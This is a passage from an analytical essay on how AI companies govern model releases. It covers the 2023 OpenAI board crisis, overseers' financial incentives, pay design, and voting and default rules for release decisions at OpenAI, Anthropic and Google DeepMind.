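Nobody knows how many of the 700 would have left. Signing carried little risk, and if the threat worked, the signers would keep their jobs and probably their share sale. But a letter like this can also be self-fulfilling. Suppose an employee's shares are worth $5 million if everyone stays and lose value in proportion as people leave, while Microsoft's offer is worth $2 million. The employee is better off staying if fewer than 60 percent of colleagues leave, and better off leaving if more do. Everyone staying and everyone leaving are then both stable outcomes, and hundreds of public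 signatures give each employee reason to expect that the others will leave.

The directors could take the threat to leave seriously without believing every signer. If 90 percent of the staff signed and only half the signers meant it, 45 percent of the staff would have left, which is past both tipping points.

### What might have changed the result

The board might have held out if the staff had been less able to take OpenAI's value with them. Matteo Gatti's 2024 review for Jotwell explains that Tallarita compared Microsoft's plan to hire them to buying OpenAI without paying its shareholders. OpenAI would have kept its code and trained models, but its researchers knew how to build new ones and Microsoft had the computers. A contract forbidding Microsoft to hire the staff would have blocked their easiest way to leave, though agreements between companies not to hire each other's workers can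 break competition law. The staff would still have had other options. Nadella testified that he was also trying to stop Altman and Brockman from founding a new company or joining Google or Musk's xAI.

The timing of the share sale was particularly bad for the board. If Thrive had paid for the shares a month earlier, or been bound to buy them no matter who ran the company, the employees would have had less to lose from Altman's dismissal. But they would also have been richer and freer to leave, so this remedy could have backfired. Money also doesn't explain everyone's behaviour. Sutskever owned a large stake when he voted to dismiss Altman, and he testified that he wasn't worried about losing it.

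*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* considers ways to weaken the link between staff pay and profit. A company could give employees more shares if it meets safety goals, or pay them in cash raised through special debt, such as cheap loans that convert into stock if the founders abandon the mission. The chapter also explains that these might not work because somebody has to measure safety, the harm may appear years after employees receive the shares, and few investors want to lend on those terms.

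The board gave few public reasons for dismissing Altman, and the remedy people most often suggest is to give better ones. Nadella said he never got a specific explanation, and Sutskever hadn't expected the employees to "feel strongly either way". A detailed account might have persuaded some of them, at the risk of exposing the people who had complained. But someone can believe the charges and still think the dismissal will do more damage than the conduct. Murati already knew what the complaints were because she had supplied much of the evidence, and she testified that Altman was "creating chaos" and at times deceived her. She still wanted him to remain chief executive and pressed the directors for a fuller justification, because she feared "the company completely blowing up" (Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026)).

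Murati's fear suggests that the lack of a ready successor mattered more. The board went through two interim chief executives in three days and explored a merger with a competitor in between. A respected insider who had agreed beforehand to take the job and stay could have reduced departures. If departures had fallen from 90 percent to 30 percent, holding out would have been worth 64 in the simpler version of the model, slightly more than giving in. But preparing a successor would have meant telling more people, and the directors were trying to keep Altman from finding out. WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman's OpenAI Ouster* reports that Sutskever blamed the rush on the board's inexperience and also criticised its legal advice.

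Taking away Microsoft's fallback would have helped the board less than it seems. Microsoft had invested about $13 billion in OpenAI over several years, part of it apparently as credits for its own computing services, and Altman once said that losing Microsoft's servers would effectively paralyse OpenAI. Nadella denied demanding Altman's reinstatement, and testified that Microsoft would still have had a position in AI if OpenAI had collapsed. Without that fallback, Microsoft would have been more desperate to keep OpenAI together, and so even keener to have Altman back. The board would have benefited because OpenAI's employees would have had no guaranteed job to go to.

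### The same comparison today

A supplier can threaten a company in the same way its staff can. Daniel Colson of the AI Policy Institute told Time in 2024 that if Anthropic ran short of money, its board might have to weigh total collapse against a compromise with a big technology company.

Amazon and Google, which together own 28 percent of Anthropic, also sell it computing power. Zinner reports that Anthropic has roughly $900 billion of commitments, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with $70.7 billion due in the year after September 2026. Its suppliers' contracts set conditions on some of its financing and specify what happens if it doesn't pay its rent. Zinner notes that these rights do not show that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic.

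Anthropic is in a stronger position than OpenAI was in 2023. It expects to keep about $117 billion from its share sales, which is more than the commitments due that year, and its suppliers compete with one another. Google and the chipmaker AMD have also paid $12.5 billion of the financing they promised by buying shares. They could have withheld some of that money if Anthropic had missed the conditions attached to it, but they can't take it back now that they have paid.

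The bargaining power of Anthropic's employees is harder to assess. Their stock now trades publicly, so no single buyer can stop them from cashing out by withdrawing an offer, although the price would fall if the company seemed about to break up. No rival could easily hire all 5,300 of them, more than seven times the number who signed OpenAI's letter. But a rival might need only the few hundred who know how to build the best models, and Anthropic itself began when a small group left OpenAI.

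During the weekend of Altman's dismissal, Anthropic's investors and customers asked its general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen there. He said it couldn't, partly because directors elected by the trust also owe duties to the stockholders. Those duties make a sudden dismissal less likely, but they wouldn't help the directors keep the staff after one. If the directors removed Dario Amodei as chief executive, the founders would still control the general shareholder vote, and many employees might side with them.

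The OpenAI Foundation can replace the company's whole board, but it now has more to lose from a fight than it did in 2023, when it had only a claim on distant profits above the investors' caps. During the trial, OpenAI's lawyers valued the Foundation's stake at about $200 billion. A crisis that cut the company's value by 30 percent would cost the Foundation $60 billion that it could have spent on charity. OpenAI's insiders also have more at stake. Brockman testified that his shares were worth around $30 billion, and Joshua Achiam, another OpenAI witness, put his at more than $10 million, according to The American Bazaar (2026). Microsoft has less reason to walk away than before, since it owns part of the company and receives 20 percent of its revenue.

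Both problems are smaller at Google DeepMind. Its owner, Alphabet, designs its own AI chips and pays employees in stock whose value depends on search, advertising and other businesses. Researchers could still leave if Alphabet dismissed Demis Hassabis, but their shares wouldn't become worthless. This protects Alphabet's decisions from a staff revolt whether those decisions are safe or not.

A board that is too weak to remove its chief executive may still be able to delay a model, because dismissing a popular founder is probably the decision most likely to make people quit. Suppose a board delays a model for two months and 2 percent of the staff resign in frustration. By the simpler formula, the company's value to the mission falls from 100 to 97.6, so the delay is worthwhile if it prevents harm that the board values at more than 2.4.

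## Who sits on the board and what they stand to gain

A board that can delay a dangerous model without losing the company's staff may still not want to. Its members may profit from the release, or may not care enough about the harm to look for it.

Call anyone whose task is to hold a company to its safety commitments an overseer, whether that person is a director, a trustee or a committee member. Let *s* be the overseer's share of the profit from a release, and *w* the weight they put on harm to other people. Someone with a *w* of 0.1 would give up 10 cents to spare strangers a dollar of harm. The overseer blocks the release when

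*w* × harm > *s* × profit.

Suppose a release would earn $10 billion and do the public an average of $30 billion of harm.

| Overseer | Share of profit | Gain from release | Blocks if *w* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| A charity with a stake the size of the OpenAI Foundation's | 26 percent | $2.6 billion | 0.087 |
| A founder with about as much stock as each of Anthropic's | 1.4 percent | $140 million | 0.0047 |
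| A director with $10 million of stock in a $1 trillion company | 0.001 percent | $100,000 | 0.0000033 |
| A trustee with no stock | None | None | 0 |

The Foundation should clear its threshold easily, since its duty is to humanity and its *w* ought to be close to 1. Its stake can still mislead its directors, because the $2.6 billion would pay for charity. If they believe that each dollar of grants does $12 of good, they will value the money at $31.2 billion and approve the release for unselfish reasons. That would be the right decision if the $12 estimate were accurate, but people who run a charity tend to think well of its grants, so the estimate may be too high.

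The OpenAI Foundation has a 26 percent stake in OpenAI and a right to extra shares if the share price rises tenfold. That right pays nothing if the price rises by less, so it makes gambling on enormous growth more attractive to the Foundation than the stake alone would.

OpenAI accepted a legal rule that has the opposite effect. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), when the directors of OpenAI's company decide safety and security questions, they may consider only the mission and must ignore shareholders' financial interests. This means they must act as if *s* in the formula were zero. The rule doesn't change what they or the Foundation would gain, and the directors will often have to decide whether a question, such as whether to cut a testing team's budget, is about safety or business.

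Removing an overseer's financial stake entirely doesn't guarantee good decisions. Leaving aside the benefits to users, a release makes owners and the public worse off overall only when the harm exceeds the profit. An overseer who receives a share *s* of the profit and gives harm a weight *w* blocks the release when *w* × harm exceeds *s* × profit, so the two rules agree only if *s* equals *w*. An overseer with no stake who counts only harm would give up $10 billion of profit to prevent $1 million of damage.

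Stakes also predict behaviour less well than the formula suggests, because people differ widely in *w* and in how much harm they expect. Sutskever voted to dismiss Altman despite owning a large stake in OpenAI. The directors no longer trusted Altman, who had told a Senate committee in May 2023 that he had no equity in the company.

### Work that nobody rewards

An overseer with no stake needs very little concern for others to vote against a model known to be dangerous, but needs more to find out that it is dangerous. Suppose one release in ten is dangerous, and reading the test results properly takes 100 hours, which the overseer values at $1,000 each. The reading raises the chance of catching a dangerous model by 10 percentage points, so it prevents an average of $300 million of harm (0.1 × 0.1 × $30 billion). It costs the overseer $100,000, so only someone with a *w* above 0.00033 will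 do it. An overseer with a *w* of 0.0001 would vote against a model known to be dangerous but wouldn't do the reading.

The same overseer would approve a model they knew to be dangerous if fighting the founders meant losing friendships and future directorships they valued at $5 million, because preventing the harm is worth only $3 million to them.

Ordinary companies give directors stock partly so that they will pay attention. Stock would also make a safety overseer pay attention, but mostly to the share price. A fee for each meeting rewards little beyond attendance. A company could hold back part of the fee for ten years and cancel it after a disaster. But if it held back $1 million and a release had a 2 percent chance of causing a disaster, approving the release would cost the overseer only $20,000 on average. Holding back a much larger sum would give the overseer a reason to call every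 model dangerous, just as a flat salary combined with a fine does for a tester.

An overseer who owns no stock in the company can still hope for a job there. Cuéllar took a job at Anthropic only seven months after Anthropic (2026) announced his appointment as a trustee. American law addresses a similar problem with auditors. If a company hires its finance chief from the team that audits it, the audit firm generally can't audit the company for a year. Requiring trustees to wait before taking a job at the company would make their independence more credible, although some good candidates might refuse to serve on those terms.

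### Paying for what a company can measure

An executive who cares about safety can still neglect it if their bonus depends on something else. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained why in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), which studies workers who divide their effort between several tasks when the employer can measure only some of them. In one example, a teacher whose pay depends on pupils' test scores spends less time encouraging curiosity and creative thinking.

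A simplified version shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose a head of product has 60 hours a week to divide between raising revenue and checking safety. She enjoys both. The first hour of either is worth $500 to her, and each further hour of the same work is worth $10 less than the one before. On a flat salary, she spends 30 hours on each. If the company adds a bonus of *b* dollars for each hour's worth of revenue work, she spends

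30 − *b*/20

hours on safety. A bonus of $200 cuts her safety work to 20 hours. A bonus of $600 cuts it to nothing, though she cares about safety as much as ever.

Holmström and Milgrom conclude that if an important task is very hard to measure, the employer may do best to pay no bonus for the other tasks either. They also suggest splitting the work, so that one person does the measurable tasks for a bonus and someone else does the rest for a flat salary. A safety committee paid fixed fees is an example of this split. It works less well if the executive with the bonus still decides how many staff and computers the safety team gets.

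Employees' stock at an AI company works like a bonus, so cancelling bonuses would not be enough. A share price can jump within minutes of good revenue figures, but investors can't easily see whether a company tested its latest model carefully.

An alternative is to pay for safety as well, much as many large companies tie part of executives' pay to goals such as lower emissions or a more diverse workforce. *The Perils and Questionable Promise of ESG-Based Compensation* (2022), by Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School, found that 52.6 percent of companies in the S&P 100, an index of very large American companies, used social or environmental goals in setting the chief executive's pay for 2020. Only 27.4 percent of those companies disclosed how much the goals counted towards total pay, and most of the weights they disclosed were between 1.5 and 3 percent. In almost every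 case, outsiders could not tell whether the goals were demanding or just gave the executive some extra money.

Bebchuk and Tallarita also apply Holmström and Milgrom's argument to the goals themselves. A company that pays for a few measurable improvements may get them at the expense of others it doesn't measure, and leave the people it meant to help worse off.

Caroline Flammer, Bryan Hong and Dylan Minor reached a more favourable conclusion in 2019. In their study of S&P 500 companies from 2004 to 2013, companies that adopted such pay later launched more social and environmental projects and emitted less pollution. The two findings are compatible, since a company can measure its emissions in tons and set a target for them.

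AI safety has no such unit, and bonuses of the usual size would be too small anyway. Suppose a chief executive earns $20 million a year, with 3 percent of it tied to a safety goal, and owns $100 million of stock. The executive can earn at most $600,000 by meeting the safety goal, but gains $1 million from an early release that raises the share price by 1 percent. A larger bonus would give the executive more reason to manipulate the measure. If the bonus depended on the number of reported incidents, for example, the easiest way to earn it would be to discourage reports.

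In his Jotwell review of Tallarita's work, Matteo Gatti thinks that pay plans still struggle to advance social goals and that companies will need more specific contracts unless somebody finds a better way to pay managers. One such contract would make executives forfeit stock if they released a model before finishing a list of tests. An auditor can check whether the company ran the tests far more easily than judge whether the model is safe. Executives would then finish the listed tests but might skip a useful unlisted one.

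### What a chief executive tells a tough board

Renée Adams and Daniel Ferreira showed in *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (2007) that replacing the chief executive's friends with independent directors can make a board less effective. A board both advises and supervises the chief executive, and it does both jobs better when it knows more. He controls much of what the board learns, and because he wants its advice but not its supervision, he may tell independent directors less.

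Suppose a chief executive has a dangerous plan. Good advice from the board would be worth $3 million to him, but he would lose $10 million if the board stopped the plan. He therefore tells the board only if he thinks the chance of being stopped is below 30 percent. A friendly board would stop 25 percent of the dangerous plans it knew about, so he tells it about all of them. He tells a tough board nothing, because it would stop 60 percent. If the tough board discovers one plan in six on its own, it stops only 10 percent of all dangerous plans.

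The tough board does better if its advice is worth more to the chief executive. If the directors were such good engineers that their advice was worth $7 million to him, he would talk to them despite a 60 percent chance that they would stop him. Expertise therefore helps directors understand what they hear and also makes their independence more useful. The board could also learn about the plan from someone other than the chief executive.

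Some evidence supports the theory. In the early 2000s, new American rules forced many companies to add outside directors. Ran Duchin, John Matsusaka and Oguzhan Ozbas reported in 2010 that the companies' performance improved where outsiders could easily learn about the business and got worse where they couldn't. The study measured financial performance, so it doesn't show that outsiders make a company less safe. But outsiders would probably struggle to learn about an AI developer's business, because its research is secret and its products are highly technical.

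The October 2025 settlement makes it harder to keep information from the chair of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, who sits outside the company's board. The chair may attend every meeting of the board and its committees, and receives everything the directors regularly get, according to the Delaware Department of Justice. Altman therefore can't ask the board for advice at a meeting without the chair being entitled to listen, though he can still speak privately with a friendly director.

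### The people in the seats

OpenAI's and Anthropic's overseers come from quite different backgrounds. The table sorts them by main career, as of autumn 2026.

| Body | Business and finance | Government, law and charity | Science and AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation's board | Sam Altman, Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo, Adebayo Ogunlesi, David Vélez, Robin Vince | Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Paul Nakasone, Nicole Seligman | Zico Kolter, Paul Christiano |
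| Anthropic's trustees | None | Neil "Buddy" Shah, Richard Fontaine, Ben Bernanke | Christopher Stubbs |
| Anthropic's board | Daniela Amodei, Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell, Vas Narasimhan, Yasmin Razavi | None | Dario Amodei |

The OpenAI Foundation's list of directors includes the eight OpenAI named and three who joined in 2026. If nobody has left, as many as nine of the eleven also sit on the company's board, and Taylor chairs both. The OpenAI Foundation announced that Vélez, founder of the Brazilian digital bank Nubank, and Vince, head of the American bank BNY, joined both boards at the same time.

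If the company's board approved a reckless release, Kolter and Christiano would need to persuade at least four of the directors who sit on both boards before the Foundation's board had a majority against it.

Overlap also has an advantage, because directors who sit on both boards know what the company is planning without depending on a summary. The attorneys general evidently wanted to keep some of this advantage, since they required only two directors to stay off the company's board and gave OpenAI a year to find the second. Christiano's appointment met that requirement about seven weeks before the deadline.

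Kolter is a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and did early work on training models with human feedback. He also advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests advanced models. According to the OpenAI Foundation, he will take no part in the Center's model evaluations or in any of its work involving OpenAI. That deals with the conflict of interest, but the government loses his help on the work he knows best.

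Anthropic's trustees are more separate from the company but less expert in AI. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a trust whose members have expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Fontaine, Bernanke and Shah cover the last three fields, but since Christiano left, the trust has had no member who made a career in AI safety.

The trustees have some relevant experience. Bernanke won a Nobel Prize for research on how banks make financial crises worse, and he led the Federal Reserve through one, so he knows how a system that looked safe can fail. Stubbs advises the government on defence technology as a member of JASON, an independent group of scientists, and has written about the difficulty of reproducing research when AI models give different answers to the same question, Kahn reports. Both could ask a company good questions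 about its tests, though they may need help to judge the answers.

The AI researcher on Anthropic's board is Dario Amodei, the chief executive. The outside directors need advice on whether a model is dangerous, and the best-informed person on the board is Amodei, who owns about 1.4 percent of the company. Narasimhan's experience with drug regulation may be the closest to his task on the safety committee, but regulators set the standards for drug trials, while Anthropic writes its own.

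Directors with business experience can also have conflicts of interest. Jay Kreps ran a software company while he was an Anthropic director, and loops presumes that he resigned because of a conflict of interest. Taylor, an OpenAI director, co-founded Sierra, a start-up whose customer-service agents have used OpenAI's models. A director in that position can gain from a model release without owning any of the developer's stock, so a ban on shareholding would not prevent the conflict.

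### Giving the shares away

At the offering price, each Anthropic founder's stock was worth about $20 billion, so the pledge to donate 80 percent covers about $16 billion per founder.

Suppose a release would make a founder's shares worth $140 million more. Under the pledge, the founder would keep $28 million and donate $112 million. If the founder placed no value on the donated money, the pledge would cut the weight they would need to place on harm to block the release from 0.0047 to 0.0009. If the founder valued a donated dollar as much as a kept one, the release would still be worth $140 million to them and the pledge would make no difference. A founder who valued a donated dollar more than a kept one would have given the money away without a pledge.

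The pledge therefore weakens the incentive only for a founder who would rather keep some of the money, and that founder is also the most likely to break the pledge unless it is legally binding. For other founders, the pledge is better seen as evidence of what they value. Someone willing to give away $16 billion probably has a higher *w* than most, which is reassuring, but may also think that their charity will do more good than a cautious release.

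Selling the shares would reduce a founder's financial stake in Anthropic more than giving them away. A foundation that holds Anthropic stock gets richer when Anthropic does, until it sells the stock and buys something like government bonds. A founder who sold nearly all their shares would have almost as little at stake financially as a trustee, but would keep the same vote through the founders' special share.

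A charity that receives donated stock doesn't necessarily get to vote it. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes two irrevocable proxies that let Dario Amodei vote shares belonging to two charities. The proxies add little to the founders' power while the founders' special share decides the general vote. But a charity that thought the company had become reckless could not use those votes to object.

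Investors usually worry about founders who have control but little stock, because such founders bear little of the cost of running a company badly. But technology companies that went public with unequal voting rights since 1980 beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over three years, while those with a single class of stock trailed by 2.4 points, according to figures by the finance professor Jay Ritter that Lichtenberg cites. The extra votes may not have caused the difference, since founders with unusually good companies are the ones who can demand them. Many of those founders also kept large stakes.

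Anthropic has also put stock worth about 5 percent of the company, or some $70 billion at the offering price, into a Public Benefit Fund, which will donate to charities and may support people who lose their jobs to AI. Kahn notes that the fund is separate from the trust, so it doesn't give the trustees a charitable reason to want a higher share price.

### A reason to act

All of these arrangements reduce an overseer's reasons to approve a dangerous model. After OpenAI's crisis, Tallarita argued that this is not enough and that a structure must also "encourage directors to pursue the social goal", according to Board Agenda, a magazine for company directors. He suggested outside scrutiny of the board's decisions and incentives designed around the social goal. He thought the best hope was to make safety profitable.

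Gatti's review helps explain why independent directors do better in ordinary companies. Investors in those companies can give directors a lot of freedom because executive pay, the need to raise money, competition for staff and the threat of a takeover mostly push managers towards profit anyway. An independent director only has to correct the exceptions. At an AI company, the same forces push against an overseer who wants to delay a model. Gatti adds that the lawyers who draft a company's rules work for its managers or investors, so it isn't clear who would negotiate a stronger incentive on the public's behalf.

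One approach is to choose directors who already care about the company's mission. Timothy Besley and Maitreesh Ghatak showed in *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents* (2005) that an organisation can use weaker financial incentives if it hires people who share its mission. Low pay may even help by putting off candidates who want the job for the money.

Christiano seems to be someone who needs no bonus to read the test results, because he thinks the stakes are so high. In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he puts the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4 percent within a year and 15 percent within three, and writes that most people could die. If half of humanity would die, an overseer who lowered the three-year risk from 15 to 14.85 percent would save about 6 million lives on average.

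But strong concern about safety can also make overseers keep quiet. Overseers who think their presence makes the company safer have a reason to avoid any fight that might end their time on the board, and each time they can tell themselves that a more important fight is coming. Choosing people for their motives also works only if those who appoint them want overseers who will say no.

Tallarita's advice on choosing directors concerns cognitive distance, his term for the gap between how AI developers and outsiders see the risks. He thought the board that dismissed Altman may have had too little of it because it included many AI experts, and that the business people who followed might also have too little. He wanted AI companies to look for directors who think differently, and to reward open-minded debate and the time directors put in.

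A director's career is a poor guide to whether they will challenge management. Christiano used to work at OpenAI, yet he believes the industry, including OpenAI, is not on course to reduce the risk from AI to an acceptable level. A banker who has never worked in AI might accept management's view. Outsiders may also be told less, because in Adams and Ferreira's model a chief executive has less reason to confide in directors whose advice is no use to him.

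Outside scrutiny could reward good overseers without paying them, since people who join these boards late in successful careers probably care about their reputations. But this only works if outsiders know what the overseers did. Ellen Aprill told Stokel-Walker that it is "really hard to know how well a company is governed" because companies don't have to publish much. Overseers may therefore get no credit for talking a company out of a dangerous release and no blame for never opening the test results.

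## Who can stop a release, and by what vote

An overseer who concludes from test results that a model is too dangerous still needs the power to stop its release. Whether one objection is enough depends on the voting rule and on what happens if nobody votes.

### If nobody answers

In the United States, a drug company can't sell a new medicine until the Food and Drug Administration approves it. Vitamin pills need no approval, and the agency has to act afterwards if they turn out to be unsafe. When the agency is short of staff, good medicines reach patients late and unsafe pills stay on sale.

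An AI company can likewise require its overseers to approve a release, or let the release go ahead unless they veto it. The two rules give the same result if a single overseer reviews every model in time. But suppose the overseer passes 90 percent of safe models and 20 percent of dangerous ones, and is so busy that only 60 percent of reviews are ready by the launch date.

| Rule | Safe models out by the deadline | Dangerous models out by the deadline |
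|---|---|---|
| Release needs a yes | 54% | 12% |
| Release goes ahead unless the overseer says no | 94% | 52% |
| The same, after a waiting period in which the overseer finishes 90 percent of reviews | 91% | 28% |

A slow overseer causes delay under the first rule, but under the second the company releases more than half of the dangerous models, most of them without review. A waiting period is a compromise. American merger law uses one, requiring large companies to notify the government and usually wait 30 days before they complete a merger.

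Whether a release requires the overseers' approval or only their silence also affects how the company treats them. If it needs their approval, the company benefits from giving them clear evidence early, but if silence is enough, it can benefit from sending them more than they can read the night before. Requiring approval also creates a record of who approved the release, which makes it harder for overseers to leave the test results unread without anyone noticing. But it also lets an overseer block a harmless model by doing nothing, without ever giving a reason.

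### Two reviewers

A company that worries about one reviewer's mistakes can add a second reviewer. *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, by Raaj Kumar Sah and Joseph Stiglitz (1986), compares two kinds of organisation: hierarchies, in which a project needs approval from everyone in a chain, and polyarchies, in which any one person can approve it.

Suppose each reviewer again passes 90 percent of safe models and 20 percent of dangerous ones, and they judge independently. If both must approve, 81 percent of safe models (0.9 × 0.9) and 4 percent of dangerous ones (0.2 × 0.2) get through. If either can approve alone, a model is blocked only when both reject it, so 99 percent of safe models and 36 percent of dangerous ones get through. The last two columns of the table assume that one model in ten is dangerous and that holding back a safe model costs $1 billion.

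| Rule | Safe models released | Dangerous models released | Average loss per model if a wrong release costs $30 billion | Average loss if it costs $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 90% | 20% | $690 million | $110 million |
| Both must approve | 81% | 4% | $291 million | $175 million |
| Either may approve | 99% | 36% | $1,089 million | $45 million |

With these numbers, requiring approval from both reviewers is best when a wrong release is more than about five times as harmful as a wrong delay. Below that ratio, it is better to require approval from only one of them. The ratio is probably far above five for a model that might help someone attack hospitals, but it may be below five for a small update to an existing chatbot, in which case requiring two approvals would mostly waste time.

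Managers can get around a strict rule by resubmitting a rejected model after a small change. If the reviewer judges it afresh each time, a dangerous model has a 49 percent chance of passing at least once in three attempts. A refusal should therefore stand until there is new evidence or a real change in the model.

A second reviewer also adds much less if he relies on the first one's work. Suppose he examines the raw test results for one model in four and otherwise accepts his colleague's report. The share of dangerous models that get through falls only from 20 percent to 16 percent, although the company can truthfully say that two people approved every release.

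### Counting votes

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, showed that if the members of a group judge independently and each is right more often than not, a majority is right more often than one member alone. If five members are each right 70 percent of the time, a majority of them is right about 84 percent of the time. With eleven members, this rises to about 92 percent. But if each member is right only 40 percent of the time, a majority of five is right just 32 percent of the time, so adding people who don't understand the evidence makes the group's decisions worse.

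The result also fails when the members rely on the same information. If all five follow the same briefing, and it is right 70 percent of the time, the majority is also right 70 percent of the time. Similarly, if the company's tests miss the danger in 15 percent of dangerous models, reviewers who have only those tests will pass that 15 percent, however many reviewers there are.

A simple majority is also the wrong rule when one kind of mistake is much worse than the other. Let *R* be the cost of releasing a dangerous model and *D* the cost of holding back a safe one. Release is the better choice when the probability of danger is below

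*D* / (*R* + *D*).

If *R* is 30 times *D*, that is about 3.2 percent. Suppose again that one model in ten is dangerous and that five members are each right 70 percent of the time. If three of them find the model safe and two don't, the chance that it is dangerous is still 4.5 percent, so the company should hold it back. If four find it safe, the chance is 0.9 percent and the company should release it.

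| Cost of a wrong release compared with a wrong delay | Release if the chance of danger is below | Yes votes needed out of five |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 50% | 2 |
| 10 times | 9.1% | 3 |
| 30 times | 3.2% | 4 |
| 300 times | 0.33% | 5 |

Requiring four yes votes for release would stop 97 percent of dangerous models, but it would also hold back 47 percent of safe ones. If a wrong release does more than about 620 times as much harm as a wrong delay, even five yes votes don't justify release, so the company needs better tests.

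Requiring a unanimous vote when the stakes are high can backfire, as Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer explained in *Convicting the Innocent* (1998). They studied juries, but the argument also applies to releases. Suppose all five members must approve a release, and one has seen something worrying. Her vote changes the result only if the other four vote yes. If they are voting yes because their own evidence looks good, hers is probably a false alarm, so she votes yes too. But the others can reason the same way, and then she can learn much less from their yes votes than she thinks.

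The effect grows with the size of the group. Suppose half of all models are dangerous, and fifteen members each have independent evidence that is right 80 percent of the time and want to release a model only if it is at least 90 percent likely to be safe. If they all reason as Feddersen and Pesendorfer describe, unanimity releases 0.7 percent of dangerous models and only 34 percent of safe ones. A rule requiring nine votes would release 0.1 percent of dangerous models and 98 percent of safe ones. The nine-vote rule is also incentive-compatible, meaning that each member does best by voting according to her own evidence. Her vote is decisive only when the others split eight to six in favor of release, and her evidence then determines whether the model meets the 90 percent threshold.

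Real committees talk before they vote, and members who want the same thing can tell each other what they have seen, which removes most of the problem. *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (Serena Guarnaschelli, Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey, 2000) found that many people in a laboratory voted against their own evidence under a unanimity rule, much as the theory predicts. But larger groups made fewer wrongful convictions, while the theory predicts more. The warning about unanimity applies best to a committee whose members vote by email after reading separate material.

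### From test to launch at OpenAI

OpenAI's staff run automated tests on a new model and send a summary of the results to the Safety Advisory Group, which consists of leaders from different parts of the company. The group judges whether the model has crossed a danger threshold, and it can ask for slower, more thorough tests. If the model has crossed one, the group also reviews a report on the safeguards. It can then recommend release, further testing or stronger safeguards. Its chair makes any decisions the group needs to make.

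Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, the chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the decision and accepts whatever risk remains. He can also decide without the advisory group, which has no power to "filibuster". He or his delegate appoints the group's members for one-year terms and chooses the chair. The group is not a second reviewer in Sah and Stiglitz's sense, because its refusal doesn't stop a release. It can still have a lot of influence, since an executive who released a model against its written advice would look very bad after an accident.

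The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) of the OpenAI Foundation's board is the first body outside management that can stop a release. Under the October 2025 undertakings, it can do so even when the model is within the company's own risk thresholds. The foundation's full board can also reverse a decision under the framework.

It is less clear whether a release can go ahead if the committee does nothing. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the committee will have an "effective approval right" over the company's safety and security actions, which suggests that a release needs the committee's approval. Another paragraph gives the committee authority to require safeguards or halt a release, which suggests that a release can go ahead unless the committee halts it. A separate contract between the company and the Foundation is supposed to settle the details.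 OpenAI has not made that contract public, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by critics of the restructuring.

The difference matters because of the committee's size. OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices*, from September 2024, named four members: Zico Kolter, Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman. If those four still serve and decide by majority, a two-two split can neither approve a release nor halt one. Suppose each member independently votes to release 90 percent of safe models and 20 percent of dangerous ones. If a release needs the committee's approval, 2.7 percent of dangerous models and 95 percent of safe ones get through. If a release goes ahead unless the committee votes to halt it, 99.6 percent of safe models get through, but so do 18 percent of dangerous ones, almost seven times as many as under the first rule.

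Those rates are optimistic because the members don't have independent evidence. Under the 2024 arrangement, the company's leaders brief the committee on safety evaluations for major releases. Three of the committee's four members also sit on the company's board, so any majority to halt a release would include at least two people who help run the business.

Two documents from 2026 concern the committee's role but don't change its power to halt a release. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May to comply with Californian and European law, rules out deploying a model if the remaining risk is above acceptable levels. It defers to the older Preparedness Framework on who makes that judgement, which leaves the decision with the chief executive. Management must present important changes to the new framework to the SSC "for oversight", a weaker requirement than obtaining its consent.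 The second document is a rewrite of the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI announced in August. The old text predates the restructuring and doesn't mention the committee's own power to halt a release, so OpenAI could use the rewrite to state which default applies. OpenAI would have to notify California's attorney general before making any material change to the committee's authority.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

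Anthropic leaves release decisions to its Responsible Scaling Officer. Under its 2025 policy, the officer and the chief executive decided together. They had to inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead, but they didn't need a vote from either.

Telling the directors first gives them time to object, so the 2025 arrangement resembled a rule that a release goes ahead unless the board says no. The board can overrule management by ordinary majority vote, as any Delaware board can. Stokel-Walker found that the prospectus doesn't settle who has the final say.

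The trustees have no vote on releases. They could replace directors who refused to intervene, but that would take time, so their power is better suited to correcting a pattern of bad decisions than to stopping a launch next week.

Under Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework, a model that has reached a critical capability level cannot go on general release until a governance body within the company accepts the written case that the risk is manageable. An earlier version listed examples of such bodies, including DeepMind's AGI Safety Council. The September framework gives Alphabet's directors no vote of their own.

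| Company | Who decides on a release | Part played by people outside management | If those outsiders do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The chief executive or a delegate, with advice from the Safety Advisory Group | The SSC can halt it and may have to approve it | Unclear |
| Anthropic | The Responsible Scaling Officer, with the chief executive under the 2025 policy | The board can overrule management | The release goes ahead |
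| Google DeepMind | An internal governance body must accept the safety case | No set part | The release goes ahead once the internal body agrees |

On paper, OpenAI gives outsiders the most explicit power over a single release. DeepMind's rule that somebody must approve a release protects well against overlooked problems and rushed launches. It protects less well against a release that Google's leadership badly wants, because the approvers work for Google.

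### The record so far

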